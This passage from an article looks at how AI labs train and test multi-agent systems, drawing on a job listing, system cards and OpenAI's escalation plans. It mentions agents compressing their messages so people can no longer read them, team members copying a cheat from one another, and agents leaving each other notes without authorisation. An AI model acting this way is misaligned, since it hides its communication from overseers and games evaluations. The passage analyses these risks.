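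Anthropic's job listing *Staff+ Research Scientist, Multi-Agent* describes similar aims. It describes making Claude "maximally effective and safe within large groups" as a challenging new area of reinforcement learning. Its sample projects include building environments that train groups of Claudes to solve problems together efficiently and designing a test of how large teams of agents interact. The listed qualifications include an appreciation of incentives and mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. The listing does not show how much of this Anthropic has already built.

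Training agents for efficiency alone is risky. Anderson points out that agents trained to work together under a limit on tokens or turns have a reason to shorten their messages, which may make the messages harder for people to read. A developer could counter this by also rewarding messages that an outsider can understand, though the agents would then use more tokens on each job.

Public tests of how models interact are less extensive than the plans to train them for it. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the system card for Claude Opus 5 contained some basic tests of multi-agent capability, and that Vending-Bench Arena was the only other multi-agent evaluation in any system card. He didn't count the self-conversations in the cards for Claude Opus 4 and Mythos Preview, which tested how two instances behave together without a task. Capability tests also don't measure conduct, since a team of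 models could score highly on joint programming even if its members copied a cheat from one another.

In its plan of action, OpenAI promises more training and evaluation of multi-agent interactions to make agents robust to messages sent over unverified channels. It also lists unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, as a sign that can trigger escalation to its safety staff. That would have applied to the notes that agents left each other in May.

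Most of this work concerns agents that have been given a task. Anthropic reports that agents already cooperate well when they can treat each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Subagent training mainly gives practice in the first kind of relationship. The conversations in which copies of Claude drifted into bliss or endless farewells fit neither kind, because nobody had asked for a result. An environment that rewards groups for solving problems would not score such conversations.
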